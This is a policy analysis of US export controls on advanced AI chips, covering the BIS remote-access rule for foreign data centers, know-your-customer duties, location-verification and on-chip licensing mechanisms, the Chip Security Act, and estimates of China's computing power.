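An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they are going to a foreign data center that gives, or will give, companies from restricted countries access to chips that together exceed 12 million TPP. The restricted countries are China, Russia, Iran and nineteen others under American arms embargoes, plus Macau. A company counts if its headquarters or its ultimate parent is in one of them. The rule covers data centers in Norway as well as Malaysia, but not in Texas, because chips installed in the United States have not been exported, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out.

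Operators cannot avoid the limit just by splitting a cluster between buildings. BIS counts "linked data centers" together. These are separate sites that share work or balance their loads as a single resource, even if only a digital network connects them.

According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company, helps to train them, or provides models to one. If a Singaporean start-up rented a thousand H100s to train a model for Alibaba, the data center it rents from would come under the rule. BIS is stricter here than it was in the Diffusion Rule, which placed no new restrictions on customers who used a finished model over the internet.

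The duty continues after delivery. If a data center buys chips for local customers and later rents more than 12 million TPP of them to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs its permission, even though the chips have not moved. The supplier must warn the buyer of this at the time of sale.

### What 12 million TPP can do

Dividing the limit by an H100's TPP gives the number of chips:

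12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s.

Dividing the total TPP by 16 gives the speed of those chips at 16-bit arithmetic, about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Large training runs often achieve around 40% of the rated speed, or 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s here. The time needed to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount used in the EU's AI Act, is then:

10²⁵ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 33 million seconds, or about 386 days.

That is nearly 13 months if all 758 chips work on one training run without interruption. At 30% of the rated speed, the run would take about 17 months, and at 50% about 10. Doing all the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers could halve the time, but in practice some of the arithmetic has to stay at higher precision.

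Leading developers don't spend a year on a training run with hardware that becomes more outdated every month. The largest AI site in June 2025 had about 400 times the computing power that this limit allows. The limit BIS set is therefore far below what it takes to train a leading model.

The limit still allows enough chips to train a good model from an earlier generation. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100. The same run would take about five months on 758 of these chips. A Chinese company could also use them to serve finished models to customers or run small experiments.

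WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low", and it is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a single small buyer import each year without a licence. But the new limit counts only computing power that reaches restricted companies, while the Diffusion Rule's allowance applied to any buyer outside the restricted countries. A data center with 100,000 H100s can rent 758 of them to restricted companies and the rest to Indonesian banks and stay under the new limit.

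The number of chips needed to reach the threshold will fall as chips improve, because BIS set the threshold in TPP without a schedule for raising it. National Law Review calculates that 334 B200s already exceed it. Five NVIDIA racks of 72 B200s each also exceed it, and they fit in one row of a server room. The 758 H100s needed to reach the threshold draw less than one megawatt, while in May 2025 BIS suggested that exporters look more closely at data centers above ten megawatts.

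The count seems to exclude the H20, an older NVIDIA chip that runs models well. The rule covers chips in entry 3A090 of the export list, and NVIDIA designed the H20 to fall just outside that entry. Under the published definitions, a Malaysian data center could rent any number of H20s to Chinese companies. BIS could change this by letter, as it did in April 2025 for sales of the H20 to China.

### Know-your-customer checks

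Before November, a seller who saw no red flags could generally rely on what the buyer said. Sellers of chips and servers must now ask a foreign data center how it checks its own customers and whether anybody in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. They must also keep the answers so they can show them to BIS.

If a data center cannot or will not provide this information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use, and the seller must either resolve the doubt or apply for a licence. In the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases, much depended on what the companies knew about their customers. Under the new rule, a company that sells to a data center without getting this information has a much weaker defence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" still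 includes awareness of a high probability of prohibited use, so a seller cannot rely on a complete set of documents that it has good reason to doubt.

Operators are also legally responsible, even if someone else imported the chips. WilmerHale finds no exception for foreign data centers run by American companies, so Microsoft and Oracle have to check their customers in Malaysia as a local operator would. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises companies that finance data centers to also review who owns the customers, since existing contracts may now need a licence.

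Operators already supplying more than the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to obtain a licence. BIS has threatened those that stay above the limit without one with "future export restrictions". It has not explained what happens to an operator that applies in time but receives no answer.

The rule does not apply to data centers that supply restricted companies only with computing for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content. This could help a company like ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on such a system. The exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS, and the software may not generate new content. But the same chips can also train a language model, and a report filed before the sale will not reveal whether a company later uses them that way.

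### Five more countries and the chip factories

BIS also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer intends to do with them. It considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in all five, and can add more countries to the list. Including those covered by earlier rules, buyers in about 45 countries now generally need a licence.

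Buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent don't need this licence if the supplier reports the shipments every month. These reports include the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date (National Law Review, 2026). The reports and licence files should give BIS a fairly good count of lawful shipments to the five countries, but they don't show where a chip is a year later.

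The rule gives chip factories new duties because a Chinese company can also design its own chip and have it made abroad. BIS already presumed that certain advanced processors were AI chips above its limits unless the factory or packaging company could show otherwise. The rule removes some of the ways to rebut that presumption when the designer comes from a restricted country or one of the five new ones. Factories and packagers also need a licence to hand over an advanced AI chip, wherever it is going, if BIS has neither approved nor authorised its designer. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers, who cannot qualify as "authorised" and need individual approval.

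BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule at the same time. This ended the country quotas, the control on model weights, the small-order exemption and the scheme for trusted data center operators. The worldwide rule on foreign-made chips survived, so a TSMC chip remains under American jurisdiction after it is built into a foreign server.

### Whether BIS can find a breach

The Diffusion Rule's quotas depended mostly on BIS's licence files. BIS could count the chips it had approved for Poland, even if it did not know where they went afterwards. To enforce the new limit, BIS has to know who is using the chips in a foreign building. That is a better measure of what worries the government, but it is much harder to check.

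One difficulty is establishing who owns a customer. NVIDIA said it had confirmed that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders, but Megaspeed began as an offshore unit of a Chinese company. BIS asks about control as well as ownership to cover such cases, and it included indirect ownership partly to prevent evasion through spin-offs. Data center operators still depend on what customers tell them, and few could trace a shareholder who holds shares on someone else's behalf. The presumption of knowledge applies when information is missing, but false documents that look plausible protect the seller unless it had reason to suspect them.

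A Chinese company could also rent slightly less than the limit from many data centers. Thirteen unconnected sites would provide nearly 10,000 H100s. If the company combined the sites for a single training run, they would probably become linked data centers and count together. But it could run finished models, test small ones or generate training data without linking the sites. Each operator would see only its own customer, and no seller could add up the total.

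BIS has a second test that makes this harder. According to Holland & Knight, BIS interprets its 2023 rule as requiring a licence when a Chinese company is the exclusive or main remote user of a data center, with more than half of the computing capacity. A site with 500 H100s, all rented to one Chinese company, is below 12 million TPP but would need a licence under this test. To divide up its use, a company would therefore have to be a minority customer at every data center it uses, which is possible at large commercial ones.

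The operator keeps the records of who used which chips, and has a financial reason to omit a good customer. An inspector can count the machines and confirm that they run, but cannot tell who used them last week. In 2025 BIS had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. The limit also corresponds to less than a megawatt, which is less than a tenth of the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to detect data centers reliably.

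BIS can cut off an operator's supply of American chips, which is a strong sanction against operators who want to stay in business. Chips go out of date within a few years, so an operator that loses this supply over one Chinese customer will soon have little to offer its other customers. Large cloud companies will probably check carefully or give up some Chinese business, but a small company set up to serve one buyer has much less to lose. BIS has also warned governments that tolerate evasion. It could respond by restricting imports or blacklisting companies, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

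Because American data centers are excluded, a Chinese company that loses its access in Malaysia can take the easier route of trying to rent in the United States. Patel described ByteDance as a large customer of American cloud companies in early 2025. American investigators could at least demand records from data centers in the United States without asking another government for help.

Even when BIS knows exactly what a data center supplies, the 12 million TPP threshold only triggers a case-by-case review of licence applications. For the five new countries, BIS has said it will consider national security, the quality of the country's export controls and its cooperation with BIS. The criteria for data centers are still an open question, according to Legal 500. The same form of review allowed the H200 sales to China, so the actual limit may vary with trade relations.

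### Doubts about BIS's authority

BIS might also lack the power to enforce parts of the rule. Its established advice to cloud companies was that providing computing power fell outside the export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over such services. WilmerHale reads that support as a sign that BIS thought the law had to change. The House of Representatives has passed a remote-access bill, ETV Bharat reported, but the bill had not become law when BIS issued the rule.

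BIS can reply that it regulates the chips, which are under its jurisdiction wherever they go, and that it has long restricted what buyers may do with exported goods. This argument is strongest for a new sale to a data center that already serves Chinese companies. It is weaker when a foreign operator bought the chips lawfully years ago and only the customer has changed. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify which existing prohibition those operators would break by continuing without a licence.

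BIS's reading of the 2023 rule has caused more surprise. BIS now says the rule always covered data centers used mainly by Chinese companies, and it has told anyone who broke the rule to come forward. National Law Review's first article mocks the idea that companies had spent three years under a ban they could not see. An operator that reports itself admits to conduct that BIS's advice seemed to permit, while one that stays silent risks a heavier penalty if BIS finds out.

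Governments in the affected countries have also begun to adjust. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. Those figures could help BIS check what exporters tell it, although they would not identify the customers. BIS is accepting comments on its rule until 19 January 2027 and may revise it afterwards, but the deadline for existing operators falls only four weeks after the comment period ends.

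## Checking where a chip is and what it is doing

BIS learns where a chip is and who is using it mainly from documents provided by companies that make money from the chip. Inspectors and auditors could independently check some of this information with existing methods. Chips that record or limit their own activity would give officials more information, but so far they exist mostly as designs.

### Checks possible within a year

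Avellar and Grunewald looked for checks that could begin within about a year, using existing law and technology. BIS, the exporter or an independent auditor could carry out the checks, although BIS has no system for accrediting auditors. The table gives the ratings for each check.

| Check | Effectiveness | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing a sample of chips through sales and shipping documents | Low | Not invasive |
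| On-site inspection | High | Invasive |
| Video from fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random requests to return a chip | High | Relatively invasive |
| Timing a chip's replies to locate it | High | Not invasive |
| Stricter know-your-customer checks, and audits of them | Medium | Not invasive |
| Comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business | Low | Not invasive |
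| Audit of the computing power a cloud company supplies | Medium | Relatively invasive |

Avellar and Grunewald based the ratings on their own judgement and did not test the methods. They considered three kinds of adversary: well-funded bodies linked to a state, commercial buyers hiding behind shell companies, and brokers set up to resell chips. "High" means all three would find a check difficult to evade, "medium" means a sophisticated adversary could find a way round it, and "low" means a moderately funded adversary could defeat it without help.

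A high rating for on-site inspections seems too high given the replica servers in the Super Micro case. It makes more sense for the stricter inspections that Avellar and Grunewald recommend, in which inspectors verify the identity of everyone who shows them round, check that the machines run and look for tampered labels. Inspectors could also verify a running chip's identity using a secret key built into its hardware, which a replica would not have.

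Inspectors also need to know which chips should be in the building. BIS has records of what exporters shipped there, but most data centers do not have to keep an inventory for BIS. Tracing documents does not fill this gap, because chips become hard to trace once a foreign reseller owns them, and smugglers can forge the papers.

Video is cheaper than a visit but easier to fake, especially now that software can generate convincing live video. The auditor can make faking harder by asking staff, without warning, to hold up a code or open a particular rack.

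With random return requests, the chip travels instead of the inspector. BIS would pick serial numbers from a register of owners and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips on paper but has sent 1,000 of them to China. The chance that 20 random requests include at least one missing chip is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

If only 100 chips are missing, the chance drops to 18%, and BIS would need about 210 requests to get back to 88%, which is still a modest burden. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. At that rate, this company would replace about 45 chips a year.

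Meeting the short deadline is supposed to show that the chip was already in the country. A smuggler who could find and remove the right chip quickly might still meet the deadline, because a courier can fly from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur in an afternoon. BIS would also have to create the register, and embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake.

### Timing a chip's reply

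The remaining check with a high rating needs no visit at all. Brass and Aarne set it out in 2024 in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which compares several methods and considers this one the most promising. It works as follows:

1. The chip maker or a regulator sets up trusted "landmark" servers at known locations.
2. A landmark sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number it has never used before.
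3. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the new number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer.
4. The landmark measures how long the reply took and calculates the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km a second. The message has to go there and back, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds gives

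200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km.

The chip is therefore within 1,000 km of the landmark. If the landmark is in Singapore, the chip could be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, but not in mainland China or Hainan, which are nearly 2,000 km away at their closest. Radio signals travel faster than light in fibre, but even at the speed of light in a vacuum the limit would be 1,500 km.

The real distance is usually much shorter than the limit, because the chip takes time to sign and the network takes time to pass the message on. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the limit. These delays matter a great deal near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule China out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that replies to several landmarks narrow the area down, because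 the chip must be within range of all of them.

Satellite positioning would be more precise, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that GPS signals often cannot get through data center walls and are too easy to fake.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers timed a cloud machine's replies to check its location. The timings were consistent with the true site and ruled out nine of 11 false data center locations around the world. The other two could have passed as the machine's location, so the number and position of the landmarks (reference servers at known locations) matter. Engineers have also demonstrated the method on H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

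The method is cheap, although accounts of the cost differ. Ansari, citing Brass and Aarne, puts the total below $1 million over several years, with several dozen landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald, citing the same report, give up to $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. Even the highest annual figure is about the price of three dozen eight-chip H100 servers.

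### Ways to defeat the timing

A fast reply shows that the chip is close. A slow reply may mean that the chip is far away, but the owner may also have a poor connection or be deliberately delaying the signal. A regulator therefore has to treat a slow reply as a reason to investigate, not proof of smuggling.

A smuggler wants a distant chip to look close. No network can carry a signal faster than light, but a smuggler can exploit a regulator who assumes that networks are slow. *AI Compute Governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, allows 0.03 milliseconds per kilometre each way and concludes that a chip with a 6-millisecond round trip is less than 100 km away. Light in fibre needs only 0.005 milliseconds per kilometre, so a chip up to 600 km away could pass the same test over a direct private line. It is safer to calculate the distance from the physical limit, although this leaves a larger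 area where the chip could be.

Stealing the key is a more serious attack. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. A computer in Malaysia could then sign the replies while the chip ran in China. They propose identifying chips by small hardware differences instead, and their method recognised up to 100% of chips in small tests. A smuggler could also take over a landmark and falsify its measurements.

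These attacks make it hard to justify a "high" rating against a state-backed adversary. Extracting keys from thousands of chips would still cost far more than forging shipping papers, and a broker who wants a quick resale might not be able to do it.

The easiest way to avoid the check is not to connect the chip. A chip cannot reply while it is switched off, stored in a warehouse or on a ship, so the check would have revealed nothing about the boxed chips that American officials saw at Megaspeed's data center in Malaysia. Officials would learn only that certain chips had never reported or had stopped reporting, which is still useful if most lawful owners take part. If 45 of a site's 10,000 chips stop reporting in a year, the cause is probably ordinary faults, but 2,000 in a month would warrant an inspection.

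Verifying a chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A company in Beijing may be remotely using a chip that is verified to be in Kuala Lumpur.

### Auditing the use of rented chips

In Avellar and Grunewald's proposed audit, a cloud company would use its billing and usage records to report each customer's total computation to BIS or an auditor twice a year:

FLOP = peak FLOP/s of one chip × utilization × seconds of use × number of chips.

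If a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days and they run at 40% of their rated speed, they perform about 10²⁴ FLOP. A provider that cannot measure utilization can assume a standard figure or estimate it from power use. Any error in that figure causes a proportional error in the total. If the provider assumes 40% but the chips ran at 20%, the customer did only half as much computation as estimated.

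The November rule limits computing capacity in TPP rather than total FLOP. To check compliance, auditors need only the type and number of chips each restricted customer can use. They can get both from the same records without estimating utilization, but they still have to trust the records. The audit would also miss a customer who splits the work among several providers, unless the providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

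Officials may also want to know what kind of work the chips did. Ansari cites software that recognises AI training from power use, network traffic and activity inside the chips. It was right 95% of the time across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise their work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes collecting evidence from the data entering and leaving a cluster, so a verifier could check a developer's account of its work. Neither method helps with undeclared clusters.

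### Chips that need a licence to run

All the checks so far leave a smuggled chip working at full speed. A chip designer could change this by making the chip stop unless someone renews its permission to run. Ansari describes a detailed design by Petrie that places thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each in control of some circuitry the chip needs:

1. Each block starts with an allowance of work, which shrinks as the chip computes.
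2. Before the allowance runs out, the block generates a random number and the owner sends it to the licensing authority.
3. If the authority agrees to renew, it signs the number with its private key.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built permanently into the chip. If the signature is valid, the block adds to the allowance.
5. If the allowance reaches zero, the block stops the circuitry it controls and the chip no longer works properly.

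At its rated speed, an H100 would use up an allowance of 2.6 × 10²¹ operations in 30 days. The authority could refuse to renew the allowance if the chip had failed a location check or an inspector had reported it missing. A smuggled chip could then run for a few weeks at most, and its owner would gain nothing by keeping it disconnected.

Offline licensing, a related scheme from RAND, would cut an unlicensed chip's performance to 1% of normal. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, so part of the idea has a commercial precedent.

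Petrie's blocks need fewer than 40,000 transistors each, so 10,000 of them would use up to 400 million of the H100's 80 billion, or 0.5%. Ansari doubts that 40,000 is enough once the designer adds protection against attackers who measure the chip's power use or disturb its voltage, but blocks five times as large would take up only 2.5% of the transistors. It is harder to design blocks that attackers with physical access to the chip cannot defeat.

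### Chips that record their work

A meter on the chip could count operations without stopping them. The H100 already has performance counters that do this, which would be the cheapest starting point. But engineers designed them to find faults, and users can reach them through the chip's firmware, so an owner who wanted to under-report work could probably interfere with them.

*Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or FlexHEG, is a more ambitious design by Petrie and colleagues, which Ansari also describes. A second processor sits next to the AI chip inside a sealed enclosure and monitors all the instructions and data going in and out. It could produce signed records of how much computation a training run used, and potentially of which data went into it, without counting the same work twice. It could also enforce licences. If someone broke the seal, the device would erase its secret keys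 and could permanently disable the chip.

A simple count of operations doesn't show whether 10²⁴ operations trained one model or a hundred small ones. FlexHEG could in principle show this because it also monitors the data. But passing all the traffic through one extra processor may slow the chip down, and Ansari finds no published figure for the slowdown. An attacker who defeats that processor also defeats every protection that depends on it. FlexHEG's designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they say early versions may have to compromise on security and strong physical protection could take several years.

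How strong a chip's protection against tampering has to be depends on the attacker. Ansari expects commercial cheats to look mainly for software bugs, which existing techniques can largely address. Better-funded groups can use commercial equipment to measure a chip's power consumption or disturb its voltage. A government laboratory can open a chip and alter its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would be extremely expensive. Ansari is more worried about a government adding a hidden flaw during design or manufacturing, which would affect every chip in a production run.

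### What is ready now and what to do about old chips

Ansari reviewed proposals for 20 mechanisms and rated how close each was to working. Where his sources disagreed, he used the more cautious rating. These are the ones that matter most for chip controls:

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | On-site inspection, cloud usage records, refusal of service by cloud companies, rough monitoring of power use |
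| Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks by software, a register of chips, know-your-customer checks by cloud companies |
| Needs research and development | On-chip metering, FlexHEG, hardware off-switches and licences |
| Speculative | Cryptographic approval of a training run by several governments, built-in limits on connecting chips |

The first two rows largely match Avellar and Grunewald's list of what could start within a year. Those methods can help find a smuggled chip, but officials would still have to recover it. Only the hardware in the third row could make the chip useless remotely.

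Nobody can add security blocks to finished chips, so new hardware would not cover the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. On Ansari's timetable, on-chip mechanisms could take up to eight years to become widespread, and factories would keep making chips without them for the first part of that period.

Chips without the new hardware would become a small share of total capacity fairly quickly. If capacity grew about 2.5-fold a year, as quarterly sales have done, all the chips sold by a given date would make up 40% of the total a year later and about 6% after three years. They could still train today's kinds of models, but they would fall far behind the largest new clusters. The time until the first chips with the new hardware go on sale is the more important delay.

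A software update can add location checks to some older chips, such as the H100, which already has the hardware key and secure functions they need. But the owner has to install the update, and smugglers will not do so. A regulator could still require lawful owners to enrol their older chips, then investigate any that nobody enrolled.

### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, NVIDIA announced monitoring software that cloud companies could choose to install, and presented it as a way to track power use, temperature and faults. The company had also privately demonstrated a feature that estimates a chip's location from communication delays with NVIDIA's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

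The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026 and is free. A small open-source program on each server sends readings to NVIDIA's cloud service but cannot change the server's settings. Every day, or when the customer asks, the program also collects measurements of a chip's firmware and configuration. The chip signs these measurements with a key that NVIDIA can trace to its own manufacturing. An NVIDIA service then compares them with the expected values and reports a pass or a fail.

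Attestation gives the customer signed proof that a real NVIDIA chip is running unaltered firmware. NVIDIA's monitoring service offers it only for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Customers with the older H100 or H200 get the monitoring without this proof, and those chips feature in several of the known smuggling cases. NVIDIA's technical description does not explain how the service checks location.

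In November 2026, NVIDIA began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, a status that brings preferential access to its chips. But enrolment did not by default require them to share locations with NVIDIA or the American government, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* adds that NVIDIA had not said whether existing partners must also enrol.

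NVIDIA went further on 30 November, when it said that all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States will have to use Fleet Intelligence and provide location information for US government audits. The software covered more than 100,000 chips at that point, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. That was less than 1% of the tens of millions of processors that NVIDIA has said are in service in approved countries.

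TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that NVIDIA also plans physical inspections after delivery but has not announced penalties for customers who refuse. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that NVIDIA has not given a start date for the requirement or explained how the audits will establish location. NVIDIA can refuse to supply a neocloud that does not comply, but it has less leverage over a reseller's customer who never planned to buy from it directly.

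### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make some form of checking compulsory. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The bill would also require chip makers to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for exploring location verification.

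According to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, the leaders whose approval the bill needed had agreed by early December to include it in the annual defence bill with minimal changes. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for more than half a century.

The March text of the Chip Security Act lets the Commerce Department choose which kind of security mechanism to require, though many descriptions make it sound like a tracking law. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the Act's definition of a "chip security mechanism", which includes software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. Periodic inspections at the buyer's site would be enough, and a location check based on timing might be too. The department would have up to a year after the Act becomes law to impose a requirement. If the President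 signs it in December 2026 with that deadline unchanged, some chips could leave the country without a mechanism until late 2027.

Rehman, who says she has no legal training, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random. A company that knows the inspection date has time to borrow chips or set up replicas. She also thinks a year is too long. The Commerce Department could address both objections by acting sooner and ordering inspections at short notice, but the March text does not require either.

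The text applies to chips that someone exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country. It therefore seems to leave out a chip already installed abroad unless its owner resells it.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA and AMD, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to questions about his account. But NVIDIA has since promised to verify locations for government audits, which makes it hard for the company to argue that the basic task is impossible. The method is still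 untested against determined smugglers.

### The back-door dispute

Opponents also worry about security. In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over possible back doors in the H20, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked*. A back door is a hidden way for an outsider to access or control a device. NVIDIA denied that its chips had any, and its security chief, David Reber, wrote that there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". In August 2025 the company also opposed any requirement for "kill switches" that would disable exported chips remotely, according to Export Compliance Daily.

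The Chinese regulator made its complaint before NVIDIA had released any location software, and the published accounts do not report that anyone found a back door. Beijing also had a commercial reason to make buyers suspicious, since it wanted them to use Chinese chips. But a foreign customer cannot easily inspect 80 billion transistors, so NVIDIA's denial does not settle the matter for a government that distrusts the United States.

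Supporters of location checks reply that the chip only has to sign a message, which it can already do for cloud customers who want to confirm what hardware they are using. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the checks, says a software update would be enough and would add no new weakness to the hardware. This is a good answer to the claim that location checks amount to a kill switch, because being able to ask a chip to identify itself does not give anyone the power to turn it off.

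It does less to address concerns about the software around the chip. In October 2026 an Israeli security company, Lava, found 32 banned Blackwell Ultra chips on state-owned China Telecom's network by looking for an NVIDIA monitoring tool. Operators install the tool for internal use, but outsiders can often reach it, sometimes without a password, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Fleet Intelligence uses technology from the same family of tools. This kind of access helped Lava expose possible smuggling, but an intruder could use it to study a lawful data center. Lava could not tell where the chips physically were, which a timing check might have shown.

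Licences that can stop a chip face a much more serious objection. A government that controls renewals could shut down another country's data centers in a trade dispute, and a failure at the licensing authority could accidentally shut them down too. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring approval from several governments, but Ansari finds no detailed design for such a system. China would have good reason to refuse chips that the US government could switch off, whether or not the H20 had a back door.

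The chip industry also expects to lose exports. But three companies that develop location technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, told Congress in June 2026 that reliable checks would speed up export approvals and open new markets. They acknowledged that they would profit from the bill, according to a summary of an NBC report in the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026). The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* similarly proposes allowing exports in return for location checks, metering and offline licensing.

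Neither side has shown how many buyers would turn down a chip because it reports its location. A Malaysian cloud company with nothing to hide might accept the software in return for faster deliveries, while one with Chinese customers might look for another supplier. The promised extra sales also depend on BIS approving exports more readily when it can check where the chips are. As far as Rehman describes it, the March text of the Act does not guarantee that BIS will do so.

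## What the controls have done to China's computing power

The United States set out to keep China short of the computing power that advanced AI needs. By late 2026 Chinese companies could use several million H100-equivalents, perhaps a tenth of the world's total, and their best models were about half a year behind the American ones. Supporters and critics of the controls mostly accept figures like these, but they disagree about where China would be without the controls.

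### Where the computing power comes from

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown. The shares in the last column are calculated from its estimates.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
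| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

A companion ChinaTalk analysis added up the work that Chinese AI companies need their chips to do and also arrived at about 2.8 million. Its author warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

China's legal imports include about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because the unit measures arithmetic speed. By memory bandwidth, those chips equal about 1.8 million H100s. China is therefore better equipped to run models than the table suggests.

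Legal imports of data center chips grew little in 2026, because Beijing kept out most of the H200s that Washington had licensed. But Chinese companies bought more than a million NVIDIA graphics cards made for gaming and design, which fall just under the American limits, and used them for AI. That figure is from *China's AI runs on American chips* by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and warns about AI risk.

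The smuggling estimate may be too low. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It also estimates that smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025, partly because smugglers moved on to Blackwell chips. Enforcement seems able to reduce smuggling. 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80% after Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips, though some of that trade may have taken other routes.

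A later and larger estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts China's supply at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 8.8 million in 2027, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews. Remote access would account for 1 million of the 2026 total and 2.8 million of the 2027 total. Those figures match the shares Singh reports from the same institute, about a quarter by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. American designs would make up about 65% of the 2027 total. These forecasts were made before the November rule on foreign data centers.

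### Rented chips in Johor

Rented chips are newer than most of what China has at home and sit in larger clusters. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from 24 November 2026, puts them at a fifth of China's supply but a third of what Chinese developers can use to train the most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Three data centers in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, hold about 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites with Chinese-linked tenants.

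The chips in a cluster mainly exchange data with one another, and the training data only has to arrive once. The delay in communicating with another country is therefore less of an obstacle to large training runs on these chips than ChinaTalk's April analysis suggested. According to 80,000 Hours, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025, each with 15 hard drives of training data in a suitcase, to use about 300 rented servers. Sending the data over the internet could have taken months.

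The Carnegie Endowment (2026) concluded that Alibaba and ByteDance had relied mainly on NVIDIA chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models. It thinks they preferred to train outside the United States because the US government can collect intelligence more easily within its own borders.

The two companies had applied to put many more chips, 1.12 million H200s, in their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. A House disclosure of 19 November showed that BIS returned the applications without acting on them. ChinaTalk calculates that those chips would have roughly doubled China's supply abroad. This is one of the few cases in which the effect of a control can be seen as a specific number of chips that a Chinese company requested and did not get.

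### What limits Huawei and SMIC

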